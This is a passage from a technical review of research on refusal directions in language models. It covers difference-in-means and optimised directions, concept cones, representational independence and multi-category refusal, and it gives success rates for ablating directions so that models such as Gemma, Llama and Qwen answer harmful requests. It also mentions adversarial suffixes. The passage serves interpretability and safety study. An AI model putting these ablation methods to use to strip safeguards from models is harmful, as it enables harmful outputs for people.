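In the 2024 design, the harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. They differ from the harmful prompts in subject, vocabulary and tone as well as harmfulness, as a request for a recipe differs from a request for help with a computer crime. The difference in means includes all of these differences. Later researchers have mostly kept this contrast. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* sets AdvBench against Alpaca, as do Leung's reproduction and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026). Even when these studies agree, they may share the flaws of this contrast.

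If a difference-in-means direction partly reflects topic, ablating it can remove refusal on test prompts that resemble the training prompts but fail on others. Suppose the first entry of an activation drives refusal and the second records how far the topic is from everyday life. Harmful training prompts average (2, 6) and harmless ones (0, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 6), which points mostly along the topic entry. Ablating this direction moves an average harmful prompt to (0, 0), and refusal disappears. But a harmful request on an everyday topic, at (2, 0), moves only to (1.8, −0.6) and keeps nine tenths of its refusal signal.

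*On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) reports that directions extracted with topic-matched prompts failed to remove refusal in Qwen 3.5 2B. Petrov sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote harmless prompts on the same subjects, for example defensive computer security to match hacking. He then extracted directions by contrasting each category with its matched prompts, and again by contrasting the harmful prompts with 400 general ones. Ablation ended refusal on all ten test prompts at six layers when he used the general contrast, but the model always refused at least nine of the ten when he used the matched one.

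Petrov attributes the failure to the small size of the refusal signal. He argues that the unmatched vector was long enough to have an effect because of the large difference in topic, while the matched vector was about a tenth as long. But the vector's length shouldn't matter for ablation, because the standard formula first rescales it to length one. If the rescaling was left out, the amount removed would shrink with the square of the length, so a vector one tenth as long would remove only one hundredth as much. The experiment would then be weak evidence about whether matched prompts give the right direction. If the vectors were rescaled, their original lengths cannot explain the failure.

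Another of Petrov's measurements fits poorly with his conclusion that matched directions are purer but inert. He took 18 pairs of prompts on identical topics, where the model refused one and answered the other, and measured how closely the extracted directions aligned with the difference within each pair. The unmatched directions scored 68.9 per cent on average, and one version of the matched directions scored 60.2 per cent. Because the prompts in each pair shared a topic, a purer refusal direction should have scored higher. The general prompts also had some overlap, since a classifier labelled many of them as touching on security, finance or military history.

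Petrov's study used only ten test prompts and one model, whose architecture differs from the standard transformer in about three quarters of its layers. He extracted seven or nine directions per layer with a clustering method, so he did not test the single difference-in-means direction. He leaves open whether the result holds for other models.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but an experiment in the forum post *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms* points the opposite way. It used 1,000 pairs of prompts that a language model wrote to be as similar as possible except in intent. One pair asked about allergic reactions at a meal, first with the aim of causing one and then with the aim of avoiding it. On Qwen-1.8B, directions from these pairs performed about the same as directions from generic prompts, and the best of them brought the model's compliance score to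 about 91 per cent. The post is informal, and a language model assigned the scores. Even so, closely matched prompts yielded a working direction in this case, so Petrov's failure is not a general rule.

Joad and colleagues instead changed the type of refusal while keeping the topic the same. They took the 32 prompts behind one of their directions, rewrote each to invite a different kind of refusal, and built a new direction from the rewritten prompts. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with it on 50 harmful prompts and checked which reasons the model gave for refusing. From this and a companion test, they concluded that their directions mainly track the rationale of a refusal and not the topic of the prompts. This is reassuring for directions built against a general harmless set, as theirs were, although it concerns the reasons the model gives more than whether it refuses.

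The choice of prompts to compare can also determine which behaviour a direction affects. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* describes a method for reducing over-refusal that finds a "false refusal" vector by contrasting harmless prompts with "pseudo-harmful" ones, which sound alarming but are harmless. The method removes whatever this vector shares with the ordinary refusal direction, then ablates what is left, to disturb genuine safety refusals as little as possible. Both vectors are differences in means taken from the same model, and only the prompts differ.

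### Replications on other models

The central result has been replicated on many models outside the original 13, but not all. Petrov's general contrast worked on a model released in 2026 with a partly different architecture, and Leung's worked on a model near the bottom of the original size range. In the forum post's tests of seven small models, one direction was enough for four, with compliance scores from about 80 to 96 per cent. The other three were Phi-3-mini, at 39 per cent, and the two smallest Llama 3.2 models, at 21 and 15 per cent.

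The post interprets the low scores as a sign that refusal in those models occupies several dimensions. In a test of this on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, ablating directions from four neighbouring layers together raised compliance from 21 to 36 per cent, which left most of the gap. A simpler possible explanation is that the search missed a better direction. The post took activations only at the final token of the prompt, and Arditi and colleagues had noted that other positions after the instruction work better for some models. The failed search therefore does not show that no single direction is sufficient.

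Some models refuse too few harmful prompts to be tested this way. Leung first tried Gemma 3 1B, which refused only about 40 per cent of them before any intervention. He had decided in advance to require at least half, so he recorded no result and moved to another model. A researcher without such a rule might have reported a small drop in refusal as a failure of the single-direction claim.

The preview post warned that the finding might not hold in future models, which would be larger and might be trained differently. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) gives a reason to take this warning seriously. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Labunets linked the strength of the single direction to the repetitive openings of the refusals in the training data, and found that refusal was harder to ablate when the openings were more varied. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*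 (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models. Direction-based removal left more refusal in the newer model in four of the pairs, but the overall difference disappeared after a statistical adjustment.

Comparing models is also difficult because each released model comes from a single training run. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much this matters for jailbreaks. They gave the same safety training to 75 base models, three pretraining runs on each of 25 sets of training data, and then repeated the safety training with a second random seed. Models that shared a pretraining run failed on nearly the same jailbreak prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, and changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779. Chang and colleagues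 did not ablate any directions, so nobody yet knows whether the effect of ablation varies as much from run to run. If it does, a difference between two released models may come more from chance in pretraining than from their size, age or safety training.

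## Searches for further refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues specified what a refusal direction should do and used optimisation, rather than an average of activations, to search for vectors that do it. They searched seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

### Searching by optimisation

The search starts from a random vector and improves it in small steps by gradient descent, the method that developers also use to train the models themselves. The model's own parameters stay fixed. At each step the procedure computes a loss, which measures how far the vector is from meeting three requirements:

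- Ablating the vector makes the model answer harmful prompts that it would otherwise refuse.
- Adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless prompts, and adding more of it makes refusal more likely.
- Ablating the vector leaves the model's replies to harmless prompts unchanged.

Arditi and colleagues used similar tests to choose among directions computed by averaging activations. Here the search uses the tests to construct the direction itself, so it can find one that averaging would not produce.

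Wollschläger and colleagues used the averaged direction to generate the target replies for the loss. They ablated it to get answers to harmful prompts and added it to get refusals of harmless ones. They were therefore searching for other ways to produce the effects of a direction they already had.

The first two requirements are separate in practice as well as in theory, since a direction can be good at causing refusal even though the model hardly depends on it. When the team dropped the ablation requirement in Llama 3 8B, ablating the resulting direction led the model to give harmful answers to only about 20 per cent of harmful requests, according to a judge model. With both requirements, the rate was above 80 per cent.

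The optimised directions were about as effective as the averaged ones for ablation. On JailbreakBench, ablating Gemma 2 2B succeeded 79.9 per cent of the time with the optimised direction and 78.6 per cent with the averaged one. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the rates were 75.7 and 76.2 per cent. The optimised directions did better on average when the team subtracted a fixed amount of the direction instead of ablating it. For Qwen 2.5 14B, subtraction succeeded 75.6 per cent of the time with the optimised direction and 66.6 per cent with the averaged one.

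The drop in TruthfulQA scores, one of the complications in the 2024 results, was also smaller with the optimised directions. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 before any intervention, 52.8 with the averaged direction ablated and 56.7 with the optimised one ablated. So part of the earlier drop came from ablating things other than refusal that the averaged direction carried. But the score still fell in all seven models, so refusing and correcting a false premise may rely on some of the same mechanisms.

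### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then extended the search from single vectors to concept cones. In symbols, a cone with the perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N as its basis contains every non-zero vector of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular basis vectors. Every direction in the cone must meet the three requirements. The coefficients cannot be negative because subtracting a refusal direction works against refusal, and the basis vectors are perpendicular so that the search can't return several near copies of one direction. The procedure computes the loss on the basis vectors and on random directions between them.

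The team tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time, and on this basis reported cones with up to five dimensions in every model. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the least effective directions in a cone got much weaker as its dimension grew, and did so faster in the smaller models. On the project's web page, *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*, the team concludes that larger models have a higher cone dimension. They suggest that a longer residual stream vector leaves more room for distinct directions. The vector has 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest. The evidence for this trend comes from four models in one family, which differ in more than size.

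In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective when the cone had five dimensions. In a related test, the team sampled several directions from a cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. The success rate rose with the cone's dimension but stopped rising at four. The team infers that this model does not support a larger cone, although the search may have failed to find a fifth basis vector. The team looked for a basis whose vectors all worked, but if there was none, they kept the one whose sampled directions did best. Whether Gemma 2 2B has a five-dimensional cone therefore depends on how many weak directions one accepts.

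Some of this pattern would appear even if refusal depended on one direction c. Suppose the N basis vectors are spread evenly around c. Each then has a cosine similarity of 1/√N with c, and every other direction in the cone is closer to c. Adding a basis vector moves the activation along c by 71 per cent as much as adding c itself when N is 2, and by 45 per cent as much when N is 5. Ablating a basis vector has a smaller effect. If an activation points along c, the ablation removes only 1/N of its component along c, which is half when N is 2 and a fifth when N is 5.

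If a single direction underlies the cone, the directions at the cone's edges should weaken as its dimension grows, and ablation should lose more of its effect than addition. Wollschläger and colleagues observed both patterns. The basis vectors tended to fail first, and in the Qwen models nearly all sampled directions could still induce refusal at dimensions where many no longer removed it. A five-dimensional cone in which ablation works everywhere is harder to explain this way, because ablating a direction at the edge would leave four fifths of the signal. The explanation holds only if removing the other fifth is enough to bring the signal below the level at which the model refuses.

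Another experiment gives some evidence that the directions in a cone have different effects. The team sampled directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and again kept the best one for each prompt. For comparison, they generated the same number of replies using a single optimised direction and some randomness in word choice. With few attempts, varying the direction succeeded more often than varying the words, so different prompts seem to respond to different directions. With many attempts, randomness had the dominant effect.

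A cone's dimension is the number of independent directions in it that are each sufficient to control refusal. Removing one direction should be enough to stop refusal, at least on the prompts the team used to test the cone, because the cone is constructed so that ablating any single direction in it is meant to work.

### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

Later layers can link two perpendicular directions, such as the basis vectors of a cone. Suppose an activation has two entries and a harmful prompt sets it to (2, 0). The next layer adds the first entry to the second, giving (2, 2), and the model refuses because the second entry is large. If a researcher sets the first entry to zero before that layer, the layer leaves the second entry at zero too, although the researcher changed only the first. If another layer copied the second entry back into the first, each entry would depend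 on the other.

The mutual weakening that Wollschläger and colleagues saw between the averaged direction and a perpendicular one is a dependence of this kind, and representational independence is the condition that excludes it. Let x be the normal activation at some layer, and let x₋ᵥ be the activation at the same layer when v has been ablated throughout the network. Two directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer,

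cos(x, r) = cos(x₋ᵥ, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x₋ᵣ, v)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between an activation and a direction. In the example above, ablating the first entry lowers the second from 2 to 0 one layer later, so the two entries fail the test.

To find independent directions, the team added a penalty for any change in these similarities and searched again. They did not apply the penalty to the last few layers, because independence there would constrain the model's output too much. They then looked for a second direction independent of both the averaged one and the first, and so on. Each new direction was less effective than the last, though clearly better than a random vector. Results varied a lot between runs, so they trained several candidates each time and kept the best.

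In the most informative experiment, the team ablated these directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The success rate rose with each added direction, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from ablating the averaged direction alone, though further additions brought smaller gains. Ablating several averaged directions from different layers gave no such improvement. If the new directions all reflected one signal, removing the first few should have produced most of the effect. The team concludes that refusal has several independent mechanisms.

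That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A model could refuse when the sum of two entries exceeds 3, with different earlier layers setting each entry to 2 for harmful prompts. Ablating either entry leaves the other at 2, so the two are representationally independent, and either ablation ends refusal because the sum falls to 2. Yet both entries are inputs to a single decision to refuse. If some prompts gave larger entries, removing both would end more refusals than removing one, as in the joint experiment. Representational independence rules out one direction causing the other, but both could still contribute to a single later decision.

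*Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum post, reports that two almost perpendicular directions control refusal of two different categories of harm in models of about 9 billion parameters. The researchers could steer along each direction separately, but they caution that they cannot yet prove that the two have different causes.

### Whether the model uses the directions that a search finds

The two sets of prompts always differ along an averaged direction, but they need not differ along an optimised one, because the search accepts any vector that produces the required replies. Such a vector might work by pushing the activation into a state that ordinary prompts never cause. It would then show a way to manipulate the model, but not how the model refuses.

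*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how such an illusion can arise. Suppose one entry of an activation tracks a concept but is causally disconnected, meaning that no later layer uses it. Suppose a second entry is dormant, meaning that it would change the output if it varied, but it has the same value for every prompt. A direction that combines the two can appear to control the behaviour, because the first entry varies with the concept and the second can change the output. The paper includes a proof that, in this setting, the illusion is strongest when the direction contains equal parts of both.

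The original work studied experiments that copy the component along a direction from one prompt to another, but the same thing can happen with ablation. Suppose the disconnected entry is 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and the dormant entry is 0 for both. Ablating the direction (1, 1)/√2, which weights the two entries equally, moves a harmful prompt from (2, 0) to (1, −1). If a negative value in the dormant entry happens to make the model comply, the model stops refusing, even though that entry had no part in the original refusal.

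Some of these cases can be exposed by comparing the effect of swapping the component along a direction with that of swapping the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an example in which swapping the component along one direction reduced the gap between two candidate answers by 46.7 per cent. Swapping the entire output of the same MLP gave only −8 per cent on the same measure, so the network itself does not produce the larger effect. Refusal searches work in the residual stream, which the earlier research had judged less prone to illusions. But the residual-stream direction that research accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than swapping the whole state. The comparison would probably reveal less about refusal, because replacing the whole state of a harmful prompt with that of a harmless one should end refusal completely, and no single direction can do more.

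Wollschläger and colleagues instead tested whether prompts can influence the directions they found. They used an automated search for adversarial suffixes, strings of text that, added to the end of a harmful request, make a model comply. The search also rewarded suffixes that weakened the first independent direction in the activations. The resulting suffixes weakened it considerably, and with them the model complied 36 per cent of the time, about as often as when the team ablated the direction.

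The result shows that text can change the activation along this direction. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on the direction when it refuses, because the suffixes are unusual strings and were also optimised to make the model comply, which they may have done through other changes. Stronger evidence would be that the model refuses ordinary prompts more often when their activation along this direction is higher, even among prompts with equal activation along the averaged direction.

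The joint ablation is also some evidence against an illusion, since the effects of unrelated accidents would not obviously add up. But each of these directions came from a search that rewarded the same replies. Wollschläger and colleagues say this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be, and suggest using more varied targets. They add that other regions controlling refusal may remain undiscovered. There could therefore be more or fewer mechanisms than the number of independent directions they found.

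### How many directions must be removed

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) comes closest to what an auditor wants to know, because it tests the effect of removing different numbers of directions from the newer Qwen3 models. Winninger trained a non-linear classifier to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones on similar topics, then ablated one, three or five of the directions along which the classifier's output changed fastest. He compared this with ablating the averaged direction and with his own reproduction of the cone search. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered with harmful information.

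| Model | No ablation | Averaged direction | Winninger, one | Winninger, three | Winninger, five | Cone search, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.19 | not run |

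One direction was enough to end most refusals in the smallest Qwen3 model, but it had little effect at 8 and 14 billion parameters. A 2025 method that sorts harmful prompts by topic and computes an averaged direction for each topic gave similar results. With one, three and five directions, it scored 0.02, 0.22 and 0.37 on the 8B model, and 0.00, 0.09 and 0.12 on the 14B model.

The table is better evidence that ablating a given number of directions is enough to get a model to answer most harmful requests than that fewer would not be. When ablating one direction fails, a better one may still exist. Winninger tried several methods, and the best single direction for Qwen3 8B, from the cone search, reached only 0.23. But he took activations only at the last token of the prompt, which is not always the best position. He also ran the cone search with the models' written reasoning switched off,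 which may have weakened its results.

Winninger's controls leave the role of the later directions unclear. Ablating up to ten random directions did not change how often the 8B and 14B models refused, although random directions are as weak a control here as in Leung's ablations. Ablating only the later directions had a much smaller effect than ablating them together with the first. Steering Qwen3 8B along the first direction induced refusal, but steering along the second soon produced nonsense, and the rest had almost no effect. So about one direction was sufficient to induce refusal in this model, but he had to remove three to get past half. He says this asymmetry might come from mistakes in the implementation or from a misunderstanding of the shape of the subspace. A third possibility is that the later directions support a refusal already under way but cannot start one.

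Size alone doesn't explain the results for the larger models. Ablating the averaged direction succeeded 76.2 per cent of the time on Qwen 2.5 14B in experiments by Wollschläger and colleagues, but only 6 per cent of the time on Qwen3 14B in Winninger's. The benchmarks and judges differ, but probably not enough to account for such a large gap. The Qwen3 models were trained differently and write out their reasoning before they answer, which may matter more than the number of parameters. The scoring also counts a reply as a success only if it contains harmful information, so it can't distinguish a model that has become confused from one that refuses. Qwen3 14B did lose accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after the ablations, and Winninger could not explain why.

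*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower estimate for two other models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. It defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions needed to reliably cause and end the behaviour. Each extra dimension up to that number should make addition better at causing the behaviour and ablation better at ending it, while any further dimensions should bring little or no improvement. The paper's score also requires coherent replies, so damaging a model does not count as ending refusal.

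For safety refusals, the number of directions was one in both models. Adding more dimensions hardly improved steering, and ablating one direction was enough even when the prompt instructed the model to decline harmful requests. This measure combines the number of directions sufficient for steering with the number that must be removed, so it gives a single number only when both kinds of test agree.

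Wang and colleagues also extracted directions in three ways and found that different directions gave comparable control, as in a concept cone. All three methods worked on Qwen, but principal component analysis did not work on Llama. A plausible reason is that this method subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts before it looks for variation, while difference-in-means keeps that difference.

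Wang and colleagues got a very different result for refusals that follow an instruction to refuse every request, even harmless ones. To find directions for these, they contrasted replies that refused a harmless question with replies that answered it. Ablating five dimensions had little effect on Llama, and on Qwen it changed refusal but made many replies incoherent. They conclude that this kind of refusal has a much richer geometry.

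Their result could also be due to where they recorded activations, which was at the end of a complete reply, after the model had already read the refusal or the answer. Directions found there may represent the text of a refusal without controlling whether the model writes one. If so, adding more of them would not help, and the failure at five dimensions would not mean that six or ten are necessary.

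### Differences between activations without an intervention

Some estimates of dimension only describe how activations vary. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, counted the principal components needed to explain 80 per cent of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. Over-refusals consistently required more components than refusals of harmful requests. In a separate intervention, steering against a single direction lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent.

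The number of components depends on how the refused prompts differ from each other, including in ways unrelated to refusal. The over-refusals came from several tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and Maskey and colleagues found that the task was the main source of structure in the middle layers. A set of prompts from several tasks would need more components than a set from one task, even if the model refused all of them in the same way. Comparing the two kinds of refusal on the same mix of tasks would reduce this problem.

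*Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025) questions whether refusal is linear at all, also without making any interventions. The researchers recorded activations for harmful and harmless prompts in six models with at most about 3 billion parameters. They reduced the activations to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which is linear, and with t-SNE and UMAP, which are non-linear methods for displaying clusters. They then scored how well the two sets of prompts separated, from 0 for complete overlap to about −1 for very strong separation. UMAP scored better than principal component analysis in every model. For Qwen2-1.5B, the best scores were −0.89 with UMAP and −0.44 with principal component analysis.

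Hildebrandt and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that refusal is non-linear and multi-dimensional, but the score does not test this. It compares the average distance within each set of prompts with the average distance between the sets, so it can be poor even when the sets are perfectly separable along one line. For example, if all harmless prompts sit at 0 along that line and all harmful ones at 10, a single threshold separates them, but wide scatter in other directions still makes the score poor. UMAP tends to draw neighbouring points together, so it can improve the score even when there is no non-linear structure.

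A fairer test would compare linear and non-linear classifiers on prompts they had not seen. Winninger reports that linear classifiers separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly when the prompts are in English and cover a narrow range of topics. They did noticeably worse on his more varied prompts in four languages, so any non-linear structure is more likely to show up there. Hildebrandt and colleagues used the easier kind of contrast, comparing AdvBench-style harmful prompts with Alpaca. They also saw the harmful prompts split into smaller clusters in one layer of Qwen2-1.5B, which might correspond to different subjects or different grounds for refusing. Because they sorted prompts by harmfulness and not by whether the model refused them, even a clearly non-linear boundary would have described how these models represent harm, not necessarily how they represent refusal.

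## Comparisons between kinds of refusal

The earlier searches were for further directions that control refusals of harmful requests, so they could not show whether a model declines unclear or impossible requests in the same way. Joad and colleagues tested this by computing one direction for each of eleven categories of request that a model should decline. They then added and removed these directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

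Seven of the categories concern safety or policy: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, professional advice the model isn't qualified to give, two general sets of unsafe requests, and a set the researchers call over-refusal. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinable answer, need abilities the model lacks (such as transcribing audio), or treat the model as a person.

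The over-refusal label is misleading because it refers to another safety direction. According to the paper's appendix, this direction contrasts the unsafe and harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. In a separate check, the researchers contrasted harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The resulting direction was almost perpendicular to the usual safety direction, with a mean cosine similarity of about 0.10, and it varied more from sample to sample.

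The same check included a direction computed by contrasting harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. Its cosine similarity with the usual safety direction, which contrasts refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, was only 0.47. The usual direction therefore seems to carry a good deal of information about harmfulness as well as refusal.

### Two clusters of directions

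Each of the eleven directions is a difference in means between 32 prompts from its category and 32 harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues report the angles between them for Gemma only. The directions for hate speech and crime are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete requests are nearly perpendicular, at 0.13. A clustering algorithm split the eleven into two groups, the seven safety categories and the four non-safety ones.

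Sampling error doesn't explain the differences. When the researchers drew new samples from the same category and recomputed its direction, the recomputed directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 or more. Overlap between the samples inflates this figure somewhat. The hate speech set, for example, has only 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14.

Of the 55 pairs of directions, 18 have cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, but values in this range are not good evidence of a shared refusal component. Ten of the eleven directions subtract the average of harmless prompts from the same pool, and this alone makes them similar. Let a and b be the average activations of two categories and c the harmless average. If the three points are equally far apart, the angle between a − c and b − c is 60 degrees, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. Three unrelated sets of prompts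 could easily produce that value. A similarity of 0.92 is good evidence that two categories have something in common. At 0.13, the two categories probably lie further from each other than either does from the harmless prompts.

### What adding a direction does

The researchers tested steering on 200 prompts, half of them harmful. Within each half, they aimed for equal numbers of prompts that the unsteered model refused and answered. At the highest steering strength they tried in Gemma, each of the eleven directions raised refusal to at least 98 per cent for harmful prompts and at least 88 per cent for harmless ones.

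The directions' effects differ more at moderate strength. At one such setting, Gemma refused 38 to 40 per cent of harmless prompts with the non-safety directions and 56 to 82 per cent with the safety directions. Joad and colleagues therefore describe the near-identical effects as a limit that the directions approach at high strength.

The size of the increase is uncertain because the baseline refusal rate is uncertain. The test set was designed so that an unsteered model should refuse half the harmful prompts and half the harmless ones. But without steering, Llama refused 44 per cent of the harmful prompts and 26 per cent of the harmless ones, and Gemma refused only 20 to 29 per cent of the harmless prompts at the weakest steering setting. Evidently, some of the labels used to build the test set did not reproduce.

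Steering also changed the stated reasons for refusal. Joad and colleagues had a judge model classify replies to 25 harmful prompts per direction, all of which the model had refused before steering. In Gemma, all seven safety directions produced mostly refusals on safety grounds. With three of the non-safety directions, at least 92 per cent of Gemma's refusals in each case cited its own limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76 per cent described the request as unclear.

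The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen. With the humanising direction, both still cited safety more often than any other reason for refusing. When the incomplete-request direction was added to Qwen, 60 per cent of its replies were not refusals, so adding a refusal direction does not always preserve refusal.

### What removing a direction does

Ablation separates the categories much more clearly. In one test, researchers ablated a single safety direction, then measured refusal in each category on 47 prompts that Gemma had already refused. The table shows the share that each model refused after the ablation.

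| Category of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Incomplete | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| No determinable answer | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Seven safety categories (range) | 0.00–0.15 | 0.02–0.43 | 0.00–0.17 |

Joad and colleagues give an overall figure of 30 to 50 per cent for non-safety requests. This fits Gemma well, but Llama and Qwen fall below it in some categories. The figures for Llama and Qwen are also harder to interpret because the researchers reused the prompts that Gemma had refused, and either model may have answered some of them before the ablation.

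The researchers also say that the ablation reduced over-refusal to nearly zero. But the harmless prompts in this test were ones that Gemma had answered before the ablation, so its over-refusal rate on them was already zero.

A second test measured how well each direction worked on prompts pooled from all eleven categories. It excluded any prompts used to build a direction and was meant to include only prompts that the model under test refused. The table gives the percentage of refusals that ablation ended. The last three rows show the strongest direction that the researchers built to work across categories.

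| Direction ablated | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety category | 1.8 | 14.1 | 12.5 |
| Median of the eleven categories | 1.3 | 19.5 | 6.5 |
| Best of the eleven categories | 14.1 | 39.8 | 91.8 |
| Strongest general direction, all refusals | 81.1 | 69.5 | 87.1 |
| Strongest general direction, safety refusals | 96.9 | 78.9 | 92.4 |
| Strongest general direction, non-safety refusals | 40.6 | 52.2 | 75.7 |

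The two tests seem to contradict each other. In the first, ablating a safety direction ended at least 85 per cent of Gemma's refusals in every safety category. In the second, pooled test, ablating the direction from the general safety category ended only 1.8 per cent of Gemma's refusals. The pooled test includes non-safety requests, but they make up only about a third of the prompts, too few to explain the gap. Among the safety prompts alone, ablating the general safety direction ended just 2.5 per cent of refusals.

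The most likely explanation is that the tests used different directions. Joad and colleagues do not say which safety direction they ablated in the first test. Ablating it ended about 95 per cent of Gemma's refusals, averaged over the seven safety categories. In the pooled test, ablating another direction, which the researchers built from selected prompts in the general safety dataset, ended almost the same share, 95.7 per cent. The figures are further apart for non-safety refusals, at 58 and 25 per cent, though the different prompts may matter more here. So "the safety direction" probably refers to a strong direction in one test and a weak one in the other.

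The main text attributes the strongest results, 81.1, 69.5 and 87.1 per cent, to one mixed-source direction, but the appendix shows that they come from directions constructed in different ways. The direction for Qwen used prompts from a single dataset, and those for Gemma and Llama were each the best of five random samples. One of the mixed constructions, averaged over its five samples, ended only 45.8 per cent of refusals in Gemma, 37.9 in Llama and 35.0 in Qwen. The results show that one direction can end most refusals in each model, but not that mixing the sources reliably produces such a direction.

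### Why most single-category directions fail

In Gemma, ablating the direction computed from any one of the four non-safety categories ended at most 4.7 per cent of non-safety refusals. Each category supplies roughly a quarter of the non-safety prompts, so a direction that controlled only its own kind of refusal would have ended about 25 per cent. The directions therefore have little effect even on the kind of refusal they were computed from. This counts against the view of Joad and colleagues, who interpret the weak single-category results, especially in Gemma, as evidence that refusal involves several directions.

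Even if a single direction controlled refusal, all eleven directions could raise refusal when added while few ended it when ablated, by the same arithmetic as for concept cones. If a category's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the controlling direction, ablating it may remove only a quarter of the refusal signal. Adding it is half as effective as adding the controlling direction, but a researcher can compensate by adding a larger multiple of it, whereas ablation can't be made stronger.

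Small differences between directions can also greatly change how many refusals ablation ends. Gemma's directions for hate speech and crime are nearly parallel, yet ablating the hate speech direction ended 0.4 per cent of refusals and ablating the crime direction ended 14.1 per cent. In Qwen, five directions built in the same way from different random samples of prompts ended between 16.8 and 63.8 per cent. A researcher who tried only one sample and failed could easily conclude, wrongly, that no single direction was enough.

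The XSTest direction in Qwen is the main exception. It ended 91.8 per cent of refusals, more than any direction the researchers had designed to work across categories. XSTest's harmless prompts are written to resemble its unsafe ones, so this result counts against Petrov's suggestion that matching the topics of the two sets produces directions that do not work. In Gemma, however, the direction from the same contrast ended only 1.3 per cent of refusals.

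### Partial removal

Gemma is the clearest example of partial removal. Ablating its strongest general direction ended 96.9 per cent of safety refusals but only 40.6 per cent of non-safety refusals, which involve unclear, impossible and humanising requests. An auditor who tested the edited model only on harmful prompts would therefore overestimate how much refusal the ablation had removed.

Some of the remaining refusals may reflect the model's limitations. A text-only model cannot transcribe a recording, and ablation doesn't change that. The classifier used in these tests also sometimes labels requests for clarification as refusals, even when the model is sensibly asking for a missing document. But limitations cannot explain all of the difference, since ablation ended 75.7 per cent of non-safety refusals in Qwen. Presumably Qwen then invented an answer or attempted the task anyway.

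All refusals might depend on one signal that is simply stronger for non-safety requests in Gemma, but results from Qwen 1.8B, a smaller model in the appendix, count against this as a general explanation. If only the signal's strength differed, the same kind of refusal would be harder to remove whichever direction the researchers ablated. In Qwen, ablating the XSTest direction ended 89.8 per cent of safety refusals and 52.2 per cent of non-safety ones, whereas ablating the direction for requests with no determinable answer ended 15.1 per cent of safety refusals and 51.1 per cent of non-safety ones.

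Refusal in Qwen 1.8B therefore seems to depend on more than one component of the activations, as in the earlier example with three groups of prompts. A single later process could use both components, so this does not show that there are separate mechanisms.

Llama shows a similar reversal, but its results are less reliable. Ablating its direction for humanising requests ended 44.4 per cent of non-safety refusals and 6.0 per cent of safety refusals. But ablating its direction for hate speech also appeared to end a larger share of non-safety refusals (36.7 per cent) than of safety refusals (9.6 per cent). According to the notes on Llama's results, the test prompts were ones that a Qwen model had refused. Llama may have answered many of the non-safety prompts without any ablation, and the test would count those as refusals ended.

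### Reasons, topics and datasets

The categories differ in subject as well as in the reason for refusing, so the directions might reflect what the prompts are about. To check this, Joad and colleagues had a language model label the subject of every prompt that should lead to a refusal. The labels fell into 18 subjects. The largest, violence and weapons, covered 12 per cent of the prompts. Politics and law appeared in all eleven categories, and technology and health each appeared in ten, so no category corresponds to a single subject. But a subject's share could still differ greatly between categories, which would affect the averages.

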